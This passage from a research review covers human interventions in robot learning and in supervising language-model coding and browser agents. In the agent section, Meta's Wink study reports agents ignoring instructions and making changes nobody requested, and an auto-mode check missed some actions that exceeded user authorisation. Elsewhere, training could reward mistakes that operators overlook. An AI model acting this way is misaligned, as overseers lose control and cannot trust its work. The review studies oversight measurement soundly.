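| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | – | – |
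| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

When the researchers ran the three shelf policies in sequence, allowing each up to two attempts, the robot completed the shelf in all ten trials. The imitation policies completed it once.

For the first ten policies, the imitation method was HG-DAgger. It started with the same number of demonstrations as reinforcement learning, ran for the same number of episodes and received a similar number of interventions per episode. Its average success rate on these ten was 54%. On the Jenga and pan tasks, where it is hard for a person to take over mid-movement, the imitation method was behavioural cloning trained on 50 and 200 demonstrations.

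The two methods therefore received about the same amount of human help for the ten matched policies, but HIL-SERL also learned from the classifier's output on every attempt, while HG-DAgger received no reward. The gap between the two methods measures the combined benefit of a success test and an algorithm that can use it.

The success test also helps explain the shorter cycle times, which averaged 5.4 seconds against 9.6. On the memory-card task, the robot takes ten steps a second and the discount factor γ is 0.97. At the start of an attempt, success after 4.8 seconds is therefore worth 0.97⁴⁸, or about 0.23, while success after 8.3 seconds is worth about 0.08. This discounting rewards HIL-SERL for finishing sooner, whereas a policy that copies the operator also copies the operator's pace.

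To test how much the corrections mattered, Luo and colleagues removed them on three tasks and provided 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. Success fell to 48% on the memory card and to 0% on the dashboard, but stayed at 100% on the pan. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded on any of the three. Corrections seem to matter most when the robot has to keep adjusting its movements after contact. The Jenga policy learned from 30 demonstrations and no live corrections.

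The researchers also plotted the intervention share during training. With HIL-SERL it fell to 0% and interventions became shorter, although the operators also meant to step in less often as the policy improved. With HG-DAgger the share did not fall consistently. HG-DAgger's success rate during training was misleading because it included episodes in which the operator had rescued the robot. The 100 trials after training are a clearer measure of what each policy could do.

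Those trials took place in fairly narrow conditions. In the memory-card task, for example, the starting position varied within a four-centimetre range. Luo and colleagues did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings.

### Allowing for imperfect corrections

HIL-SERL gives every correction the same extra weight in training, however well the operator performed it. Three later systems try to make better use of the good corrections without constraining the policy to follow the bad ones.

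SiLRI, the method in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, estimates how consistent the operator is in each state. When the researchers analysed 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative Chinese knot on a hook, they found that the operator's actions were similar when picking the knot up but varied widely in the states that required precision. SiLRI trains a network on the operator's actions to predict their average, β(s), and their spread, σ(s). It then asks the policy's action π(s) to satisfy

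‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κσ(s),

where κ is a constant. The policy must stay close to a consistent operator, but has more freedom to pursue reward where the operator's actions vary. A second network sets a penalty weight for each state, which rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls once it complies.

In tests on real robots, SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. After training, it hung the knot in all 15 trials, compared with eight for HG-DAgger and none for HIL-SERL. A version with a fixed penalty weight, tested on closing a rubbish bin, learned just as quickly at first but got worse as more poor corrections arrived. But consistency is only a rough guide to quality. If an operator makes the same mistake every time, SiLRI will keep the policy close to that mistake.

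Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, apply a similar idea to each part of an action separately. Their robot starts with a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. This model stays fixed and proposes an action, and a small policy learns to adjust it. When the operator intervenes, BEE stores both the proposal and the correction. A separate network learns to predict how a person would correct a given proposal, and how much that correction would vary in each dimension, such as the angle of one joint. The policy then has to keep the following quantity below a limit:

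ρ = (1/D) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ².

Here D is the number of dimensions, aᵢ is the policy's action in dimension i, âᵢ is the predicted corrected action and σᵢ is its predicted spread. On a phone-charging task, the operator's corrections varied about three times as much for one joint as for another. If the predicted spreads have the same ratio, a deviation from the predicted correction counts nine times as much for the joint with the smaller spread as an equal deviation does for the other.

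Across three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% for an earlier method that also used human corrections and 38.8% for the original model. The largest gain was on hanging up a packet of snacks, where success rose from 0% to 85%. On a cloth-aligning task, the operator controlled 65.3% of the steps during training, yet the finished policy succeeded in 90% of trials without help.

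ReF-HIL changes the critic, the network that estimates Q. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, point out that a later rescue can raise the estimated value of the robot's earlier mistakes in methods that learn from how each run ended. Their system trains a separate reference on successful human experience and uses it to correct the critic in several ways:

- If the critic gives the reference action a lower value than the reference does, training raises the estimate. It does not lower estimates that are higher.
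- Training pushes the values of up to ten robot actions before each takeover below that of the reference action.
- If the operator marks a state as unrecoverable, training moves its value towards that of never succeeding.

A "fence" also surrounds the actions that people tend to take in each state. Inside the fence, the policy can choose the action with the highest estimated value. Outside it, the estimated value falls with distance from the reference action, which pushes the policy back inside.

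The table shows success without help in 60 trials per method on each task.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Fit a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick up and insert a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Route two cable branches | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

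ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. On the cable task, removing the changes to the critic cut its final success rate from 95.0% to 46.7%, while removing the restriction to human-like actions lowered it by 18.3 percentage points. On the gear task, removing that restriction raised success to 100% and halved the time taken, so the restriction can also hurt performance.

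HIL-SERL's success rates here are well below the 100% it reached in its original experiments, but the conditions were different. The SiLRI experiments let objects move by up to 30 centimetres along each axis and left the arm free to rotate, which gave the robot much more to explore. Zhao and colleagues also found that HIL-SERL and SiLRI both scored 0% on the two tasks used to test them, with the operator in control for more than 90% of training. They allowed only 25 or 70 online episodes, and HIL-SERL and SiLRI had to learn a policy from scratch, while BEE started with a pretrained one. HIL-SERL's original results are evidence that it can master a confined task in an hour or two, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform in larger workspaces or with shorter training.

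### When a machine makes most of the interventions

UniIntervene adds an automated helper to HIL-SERL. The helper estimates how close the robot is to completing the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes over if progress over the last eight steps is too slow compared with an expected rate of 0.005 per step. It then searches a store of past episodes for a similar situation, finds a more promising state that followed, and uses a recovery policy to move the robot towards that state. A person can still step in if this fails.

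In tests on five real tasks, Deng and colleagues found that humans intervened in a 57% smaller share of steps with their method than with HIL-SERL. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, a relative increase of 8.6%. With 20 trials per task, that is a difference of seven successes in 100 trials, which could be due to chance. In a later comparison on a partly different set of tasks, with 300 trials per method, both systems succeeded 83.67% of the time, so the reduction in human work is better supported than the gain in success.

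The human intervention share now measures the robot and its automated recovery policy together. It can fall because the robot's main policy has improved, or because the recovery policy has handled problems that would otherwise have needed a person. The final success rate may be ambiguous in the same way, since Deng and colleagues describe a deployed system in which the recovery policy still takes over when progress stalls.

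The successor system, UniIntervene++, shows how far the human share can depart from the policy's need for help. In this version, a scheduler divides control between the learning policy and two automated helpers. One steers the robot back towards the path of a successful demonstration, and the other carries out a task plan written as code, using estimates of where the objects are. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, report these averages over five tasks:

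| | HIL-SERL | UniIntervene++ |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in training under human control | 54.03% | 0.77% |
| Steps in training under human or automated control | 54.03% | 56.04% |
| Success after training | 83.67% | 89.67% |

Human control fell by nearly 99%, but the learning policy controlled the robot for slightly less of the training than with HIL-SERL. Human control fell because a coded plan replaced the person, and somebody had to build that plan first. When the researchers removed the plan on two of the tasks, success fell to 0% on both.

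UniIntervene++ also tests the policy by itself from time to time, when the scheduler leaves it in control for a set number of steps. The policy passes if it completes the task, or if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. After several passes in a row, the unassisted period gets longer.

On a ring-transfer task, the researchers also tested saved versions of the policy separately from the scheduler. Their success rate rose from zero to 88.33% over training, while the policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51%. These tests are much better evidence of learning than the human's share of control, which would have been low from early in training even if the policy had learned nothing.

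### What the success test buys and what it costs

With a separate success test, a robot can't earn its reward by avoiding interventions without completing the task. It can also become faster than its operator, and the operator can step in to show it something useful without marking its last action as bad. Engineers can also check whether the robot completes more tasks as the intervention share falls.

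In HIL-SERL, collecting the data for a classifier usually took about five minutes, the equivalent of ten short demonstrations. But each new task or subtask generally needs another classifier, with cameras that show whether the task is complete. The engineers may also have to collect more examples when the classifier makes mistakes.

Even a small error rate matters because the classifier checks so many images. In the SiLRI experiments, an episode ended as soon as the classifier detected success. Suppose a classifier wrongly detects success in 1% of images. If these errors were independent, a failed attempt of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of earning a reward. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers that figure, but the policy can learn to return to a position that the classifier mistakes for success. The four motherboard classifiers in HIL-SERL were 95% to 97% accurate on test data.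 The SiLRI paper, citing HIL-SERL, warns that even a classifier with 95% precision can make many mistakes once training begins. In the SiLRI experiments, operators corrected the classifier's errors with a foot pedal, and the system retrained the classifier as they went.

A person can also judge success directly. For three of BEE's four tasks, the operator pressed a button when the robot had finished. This avoids training a classifier, but somebody has to judge every attempt, including those that need no intervention.

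The reward covers only what the success test checks, whether a person or a program judges success. In HIL-SERL, an operator may take over because the robot is handling a part roughly, but the takeover carries no penalty, and the robot still earns the full reward if it completes the task. Luo and colleagues had to add a small penalty for opening and closing the gripper to stop the robot from doing so unnecessarily, since a classifier that checks only whether the task is finished would not discourage it.

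## What a falling intervention rate shows about a robot that is learning

In many of the experiments described so far, operators took over less as training went on. A falling intervention rate often means that the robot is improving, but the number of interventions also depends on the operator. Researchers usually treat the fall as progress. Luo and colleagues write that the falling rate in their HIL-SERL experiments indicates that the policies were improving, and Yu and colleagues expect a robot to rely less on people as its policy gets better.

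### Faults, missed faults and false alarms

A simple formula separates the two influences:

interventions per hour = F × a + A.

F is the number of faults per hour, where a fault is any time the robot needs help. The operator acts on a share a of those faults. A is the number of false alarms per hour, where a false alarm is any time the operator takes over although the robot would have managed alone.

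| | Faults per hour | Share acted on | False alarms per hour | Interventions per hour | Faults missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 80% | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| The robot makes half as many faults | 5 | 80% | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| The operator acts on half as large a share | 10 | 40% | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose a robot makes 11 faults an hour, and the operator takes over to correct 9 of them and misses 2. If the robot then makes about half as many faults and the operator still catches the same share, the operator misses only 1 an hour. If the robot doesn't improve but the operator corrects only about half as many faults, 6 an hour go uncorrected. Takeovers fall to 5 an hour in both cases, so the count alone can't show which one happened. Operators may act on fewer faults because they are tired, have come to trust the robot or have more robots to watch.

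The ambiguity matters more when the count is also the training signal. RLIF penalises the last action before each takeover, so a policy escapes the penalty whether it avoids a mistake or makes one that the operator overlooks. If slow, inconspicuous mistakes draw fewer takeovers than sudden ones, training will favour them. LaND's repeat test on the same pavement can't rule this out, because it measured progress by the same disengagements that the robot had learned to avoid.

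In a robot-gated system, the intervention rate depends mainly on when the robot requests help. One version of ThriftyDAgger had the lowest intervention rate but still failed often, because it didn't request help when it should have. An automated helper, such as the one in Deng and colleagues' UniIntervene system, can also reduce the number of human interventions even if the policy hasn't improved.

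### How much the operator's share varies

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people miss a robot's faults and raise false alarms. Sixty participants each supervised a robot arm for 64 trials as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. The researchers scripted the arm's movements, so they knew which trials would fail without help. Half the participants supervised a weak robot, which would succeed unaided in 25% of trials, and half supervised a strong one, which would succeed in 75%.

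According to the paper, people failed to correct 11.3% of the weak robot's failures and 2.8% of the strong robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections in 2.0% of the weak robot's good trials and 9.8% of the strong robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and are more lenient with a poor one. At these rates, a person would correct about 43 trials with the weak robot and 20 with the strong one. The number of corrections would fall by 53% while the number of faults fell by 67%, so counting corrections would understate the improvement.

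However, the paper's figures conflict, so the direction of the effect is doubtful. If people miss 11.3% of the weak robot's 48 failures, about five of the 21 trials they leave alone are failures. That is roughly a quarter, but the paper reports 4.1%. For the strong robot, the same calculation gives 1%, but the paper reports 7.1%. The numbers agree much better if the labels for the two robots are the wrong way round. People would then miss slightly more failures with the strong robot than with the weak one (1.8 against 1.3 in 64 trials), although the strong robot fails a third as often. Either way, the miss rate differed fourfold between the two robots, so it is unsafe to assume that a and A stay constant while a robot improves.

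They also differ between operators. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. The robot's movements came from a recording, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they stepped in. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot time to free itself. After novices stepped in, the robot explored no significantly larger area than it did when left alone.

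A company that replaced its novices with experienced operators might therefore see fewer interventions even if the policy hadn't changed, because the robot would sometimes recover before anyone acted. The study doesn't test this directly, since it allowed only one intervention per tunnel and so measured timing rather than frequency. Also, only five of its participants counted as experienced.

### What prompts a takeover

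In the Q-OIL study, Teegavarapu and colleagues examined what a robot was doing when people took over. Eight people familiar with operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge both the robot's and the person's actions.

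Humans took over after the robot had stopped making progress, when the estimated value of its situation had levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. The robot's actions at the moment of takeover were about as good, compared with the best available action, as its actions at other times.

The researchers then tested how well different rules predicted takeovers in data they had set aside.

| Rule for predicting a takeover | Share of real takeovers it caught | Share of its predictions that were right |
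|---|---|---|
| At random, at the rate people intervened | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| When the robot's action is poor | 44.9% | 11.4% |
| When progress has stalled | 60.6% | 17.5% |

The rule based on progress did best, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong, so most of what determines exactly when people step in remains unexplained. The task may also have encouraged the pattern, because participants were supposed to step in when the robot looked unsuccessful or was making too little progress.

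The corrections were often poor. By the reference policy's estimates, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, where 50% would mean neither had an advantage. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took control. These estimates may understate how good the corrections were. For example, if the reference policy grasps an object from the right, it may undervalue a workable attempt from the left.

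These results weaken the assumption that a takeover marks a bad action. RLIF gives its −1 penalty to the robot's last action before the takeover, and its theoretical guarantee requires an expert who is more likely to step in when that action is poor. For the people in this study, the last action was usually no worse than the others, and the problem was a stretch of behaviour that made no progress. Discounting passes some of the penalty back along that stretch, but the last action still gets the full penalty even though it may have been harmless. Methods that label a window of steps before the takeover better match how these people intervened, although the right window length depends on the operator's patience.

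The same finding affects the intervention count. If people react mainly to stalled progress, they may help a slow robot that doesn't need it. They may also not react in time when a robot drops a glass, and then the failure isn't counted.

What prompts an intervention also matters in experiments that use a program in place of the operator. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and ranked the methods by their final success rates. A simulated operator that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking as the real people. One that reacted to poor actions, as in the RLIF simulations, produced a different ranking. The comparison covered only six methods, but it is a reason to be cautious about methods tested only with simulated operators.

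Training can also push the number of interventions up. The study's method, Q-OIL, gives the operator's actions a small bonus to encourage the robot to explore what people show it. An ordinary value estimate would pass some of that bonus back to the actions that led to the takeover, rewarding the robot for getting into situations where people rescue it. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping a second value estimate that ignores the bonus. When the researchers removed this separation in a small navigation task, the robot stopped making progress towards its goal.

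### Collecting data and measuring reliability

An operator collecting training data should behave differently from one measuring reliability. HIL-SERL's operators intervene often at first, to show the robot how to complete the task from many positions, and deliberately intervene less as it improves. Some of the fall in the intervention share therefore comes from the instructions the operators follow.

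The operating procedure in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* affects the curve even more. The operator gives full help for the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator lets it explore until the episode times out, unless it has already made the same severe mistake twice in the same place. If five episodes in a row fail, the operator performs the entire next one.

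Suppose a robot under this procedure never learns, and fails in a different place each time. The operator performs the first five episodes, lets the robot fail five, performs one, lets it fail another five, and so on. The intervention share drops from 100% to about 17%, or less if the failed episodes last longer than the demonstrations, so the curve would look like rapid learning.

The researchers had good reasons for this procedure, since they found that stepping in at every minor mistake made the policy depend too much on help, and they wanted operators to treat all the methods alike. They also admit that nobody can follow it strictly. But the procedure is for teaching the robot. To measure the robot's reliability, an operator should apply the same rule throughout, intervene at every fault the rule covers, and do so on an ordinary mix of work.

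Data collection often departs from that mix too. *Mulligan* (2026) describes a method that uses the policy's measured performance to direct data collection towards difficult situations. Humans controlled a similar share of frames under this method and the one it was compared with, and that share generally fell for both, even though the two methods' success rates differed in separate tests. The success rate with human help was no more informative about the policy, since the robot and operator together completed 98% of 1,009 collection episodes on three real tasks, although the policies started with low success rates.

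*Mulligan* also divides the share of frames that people control by the policy's failure rate in separate tests. Suppose people control 12% of frames under each of two methods, but one policy fails 40% of its tests and the other fails 20%. The ratios are 0.3 and 0.6. The higher ratio could mean that the better policy's operator is spending time on harder situations. On a real nut-threading task, *Mulligan*'s method had the higher ratio. But the ratio also rises when interventions last longer, and when failures are rare, a small error in the failure rate changes it a lot. The ratio helps to explain an intervention curve, but separate tests are still needed to measure how often the policy fails.

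### A test that keeps the count informative

The number of interventions is much easier to interpret if engineers measure it in a separate test, where they can keep the operator's behaviour as consistent as possible.

The test should use a frozen policy, meaning one that has stopped learning, so that the results describe a single version. HIL-SERL's 100 trials after training meet this condition. Deng and colleagues tested UniIntervene++ after training in three sets of 20 episodes per task. They also tested versions saved during training, which shows when the policy improved.

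The test should also include tasks or places that the robot has not trained on. Yu and colleagues collected data on folding a towel in three scenes and tested the retrained policy in a fourth. Even a small change to a task can reveal a large difference between policies. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, a policy trained with HG-DAgger closed a rubbish bin in 14 of 15 attempts, but succeeded only once when the researchers moved the bin as the gripper approached. A policy trained with SiLRI, the researchers' own method, succeeded 15 times with the bin in its original position and 14 times when they moved it. That difference could not have been predicted from a falling intervention rate or from a test with the bin in its original position.

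A written rule for stepping in makes the intervention count depend less on the operator's patience. *WildOS* (2026), which describes an outdoor navigation system, counts an intervention when the robot has spent more than 60 seconds within a 10-metre radius without getting closer to its goal. The operator then drives it about five metres and hands control back. Because this rule is based on lack of progress, it would catch a robot that avoids trouble by standing still. The rule Yin and colleagues used would miss such a robot because it was based on imminent failure. *WildOS* counts a stop to prevent a collision as a failure of the whole run rather than as an intervention, so dangerous behaviour still shows up in the results when the intervention count is low.

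Each policy should also do the same amount of work. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) compares navigation methods on outdoor pedestrian routes, and the robot finishes every route however many takeovers it needs. If a run ended at the first takeover, a poor policy would never reach the later parts of the route, and its count would leave out the faults it would have made there.

Operators who know which version they are supervising, as Yin and colleagues' operator did, may be more patient with the one they expect to do well. Blind tests can prevent this. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), the operator saw only an anonymous label for each policy. Five policies ran three times each on 28 matched layouts, 420 trials in all, and their order rotated within each layout. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*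 (2025) also kept evaluators from knowing which policy was running, and randomised the order. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example of a good evaluation in which the evaluator also had no part in collecting the data or training the policies.

These blind tests measured how well robots performed, not how often people took over. Blinding may work less well for measuring takeovers, because an operator who watches for hours could learn to recognise a policy by how it moves, but hiding the labels takes little effort.

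The test must also measure how often the robot succeeds without help. Yin and colleagues disabled the takeover pedal for their final trials, leaving only an emergency stop. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* counts an episode as a success only if nobody intervened, even during training. This mattered on the task of hanging up a Chinese knot, where HG-DAgger had needed about as little help as the reinforcement-learning methods, or less, but its success rate later fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated.

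Finally, someone should review recordings of stretches that nobody interrupted, because people can miss mistakes. In one tunnel in the study by Jiang and colleagues, the robot never got stuck, but at a junction it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short one it hadn't. Only a few participants noticed and corrected it. The researchers knew about the mistake because they had planned it, but in ordinary use nobody would have a list of planned faults to check against.

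A reviewer doesn't have to watch every recording. In the worked example, the operator misses one fault an hour if the robot has improved and six if the operator's attention has slipped. A reviewer who finds every fault in two hours of recordings would therefore expect to see about two missed faults in the first case and 12 in the second. The review also gives an estimate of a, the share of real faults the operator acts on. If the operator acted on eight and missed two, the estimate is 80%. False alarms are harder to identify, because a takeover prevents anyone from seeing what the robot would have done. Jiang and colleagues could compare the outcomes with and without an intervention because they worked in simulation, where they could run both.

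All these measurements need enough data. Suppose a log contains nine interventions in one hour and five in another. If interventions occur independently and the true rate hasn't changed, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time. With 90 interventions in ten hours and 50 in another ten, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Success rates also take many trials to measure. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on real robots, and 200 times in simulation. *A Careful Examination* warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they run too few trials.

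### The case for the plain curve

Tests of that size are slow. Comparing two policies on five tasks with 50 runs each takes 500 runs, or nearly 17 hours at two minutes a run. The intervention curve takes almost no extra effort to produce, because the system already logs who is in control. It also comes from the robot's real work, including awkward objects and unusual situations that a planned test might leave out.

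A lower intervention rate often goes with a higher success rate. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the method that needed less help during training also succeeded more often with the pedal disabled, on all five tasks. Teegavarapu and colleagues found the same when they used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained two-armed robot. While learning to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the robot needed 17 takeovers with Q-OIL and 36 with the comparison method. It then completed the task in 50% of trials with Q-OIL and in none with the other method. The intervention share differed less than the number of takeovers, at 18.1% with Q-OIL and 25.2% with the other method, so the count alone would have overstated how much of the operator's time Q-OIL saved.

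Whatever the reason it falls, the intervention count also helps a company decide how many operators to employ, because it directly measures how often the robots need someone's time. If the same operators follow the same instructions on the same kind of work, a large and lasting fall is good evidence that the policy has improved. Occasional tests without human help can show whether a falling count still reflects a better policy, and they matter most after a change in staff, instructions or the number of robots each person watches.

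## Counting interventions on language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses an action on a computer, such as running a command, clicking a link or editing a file, then reads the result and chooses the next action. With a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the user types a request and the agent works until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. This stretch of work is called a turn, and a session usually contains several.

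A robot's operator intervenes by taking over the controls, while the user of a language-model agent can stop it mid-turn, send a message after the turn, edit the files directly, or refuse permission to run a command. A robot's log shows a takeover within seconds of the problem. Few users watch an agent's every action, so a correction may come an hour after the mistake.

Turns also vary widely in length. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Actions vary in their consequences too. About 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's API appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Failing to catch one of these can matter more than failing to catch many minor errors, such as badly named variables.

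### Interruptions in Claude Code

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it acts, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions.

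The higher rate probably reflects a different way of supervising, though in robots it might suggest more faults. Users who have turned off permission requests have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action, while those who approve each action can refuse it beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks and have a better sense of when to step in.

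Many interruptions aren't corrections. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions of its own work. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the rise from 5% to 9%, which compares users with different amounts of experience and counts only the share of turns they interrupted. The internal figures follow one company over time and probably include more than interruptions, because Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found about four turns in a typical session, and interrupting 9% of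 those would give only 0.36 interruptions.

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. In the same study, Claude took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. Combining these figures with the interruption rates gives one interruption every 100 actions for new users and one every 133 for experienced users. This calculation is only illustrative, because the action figures group people by their rated expertise at the task, not by their number of past sessions.

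The internal fall in interventions is encouraging, but it doesn't come from a controlled test. The intervention average covers all sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, and Claude judged which tasks were hardest and whether they succeeded. Staff may also have changed how they supervised the agent over those months.

### Corrections that interruptions miss

Counting only interruptions misses most of the corrections people make. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of prompts they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. A language model labelled the messages, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be a labelling error.

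The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the open-source sessions, the agent asked in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Baumann and colleagues note this discrepancy, which may arise because the developers in their sample are early adopters who work in public, or because the two teams classified questions differently.

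Users often correct an agent without telling it. In the open-source sessions, they discarded about 30% of the code agents wrote, though some of that code may have been experiments they never meant to keep.

Users never notice some other mistakes. When the agent wrote nearly all the code, an automatic security checker found 0.47 new problems per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it all. Yet users pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session, so the rate of pushback did not reveal the difference.

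Refused permissions are also hard to interpret, because an approval is weak evidence that the action was sound. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission requests, and over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The auto mode replaces many of these requests with an automatic check, which can block an action and let the agent try another way. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and a person has to decide what happens next. Turning this mode on would reduce the number of user refusals even if the agent behaved as before. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, so it isn't a full substitute for a careful person.

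### Sharing control of a web browser

Agents that use websites come closer to the shared control used with robots. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that shows each proposed action for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the user objects. The user can also pause the agent, click and type themselves, and then hand back control. Three of the researchers tried it on 27 tasks with two models from 2024. Without an agent, they succeeded 89% of the time.

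| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous success rate | 48% | 4% |
| Aided success rate | 95% | 81% |
| Interventions per task | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| Human steps per task | 1.14 | 4.15 |
| Intervention share | 15% | 47% |

Llama almost always failed on its own, yet it needed only about 60% more interventions than GPT-4o. Most of the extra help came as longer interventions. Llama's 81% success rate with help makes it look useful, but the researchers did better without it. When an agent does work that people could do themselves, it helps to report how often people succeed without the agent as a third figure.

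The number of interventions also depends on who is supervising. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people the same agent and the same ten tasks, and had each person choose ten more. They measured how often each person intervened, how much they did, when, and how often they handed back control. Some people hardly ever intervened, some intervened late and finished the task themselves, and others made brief corrections and let the agent continue.

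Any report should include the last of these measures, the handback rate, because when the user takes over and finishes the job, the log records only one intervention even though the agent has failed.

Guo and colleagues also found that people intervened because of preferences they hadn't stated. A user might ask for toothpaste and think of a brand only after seeing the agent choose another. Such an intervention is neither a fault by the agent nor a false alarm by the user, so the robotics categories don't quite fit.

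### An automatic helper at Meta

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured interventions during ordinary programming work at Meta. A language model first searched 42,920 recorded runs for misbehaviour and found it in about 29%. In those runs, agents ignored instructions, made changes nobody had requested, repeated themselves in loops or kept using their tools incorrectly.

Wink is a separate program that checks the agent's record at regular intervals. When it detects one of these problems, it adds written guidance, which the user doesn't see, to the agent's conversation. The agent keeps working while the check runs, so the user doesn't have to wait.

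Meta ran Wink on half of its live traffic for 15 days. Engineers intervened 4.2% less per session in that half, a statistically significant difference, and the agents processed 5.3% less text. Both halves ran at the same time, so a general change in engineers' patience can't explain the result. The effect is small, but the comparison is better evidence than an intervention rate that falls over time.

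Nanda and colleagues report no success rate, so the trial doesn't show whether the agents completed more tasks. Agents recovered in 91% of runs with one piece of guidance and 79% of runs with several. But a run counted as recovered if the misbehaviour stopped and the agent made clear progress over the next 15 steps, and it could still fail later. The guidance also sometimes led the agent to end its turn and consult the user, which creates more work for people. As with UniIntervene's recovery policy, the count of human interventions measures the agent and its helper together.

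### When the user's edit causes the failure

A robot's operator may correct it clumsily, but a user's edit can make a coding task harder for a different reason, because the agent has to build on the changed code. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, found user changes in 59% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues had collected. Their framework, SWE-Touch, tests how agents respond to an edit that conflicts with the task. The researchers construct and deliver the edits as follows:

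1. Three models attempt each task, and the researchers identify the lines of code that the attempts have in common. They prefer lines the models changed to lines they only read.
2. A separate coding agent, which can see a correct repair, writes a small and plausible edit near those lines that conflicts with the task.
3. The researchers run the task's tests. They keep the edit only if the tests fail with the edit alone, pass with the correct repair alone, and fail with both together.
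4. When the agent being tested reads or changes the affected code, the system applies the edit and sends a message saying that the user made it. It can do this up to three times in a run.

The edits changed seven lines on average. Across nine models and 200 tasks, they lowered the success rate by an average of 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 lost only 1.3 points, while Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. Of the cases that a model solved in most runs without the edit, 15.9% failed in most runs with it. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since about a third as many cases changed from failure to success.

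In 63.3% of the failures that Tan and colleagues examined, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. Harmless edits lowered success by only 0.1 points on average, so the interruption itself wasn't the problem. The researchers designed the conflicting edits to work against the task, so the results don't measure how much harm ordinary users do. But they show that aided success can be lower than autonomous success, and that engineers shouldn't record every edit as a correction.

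### Which robotics measures carry over

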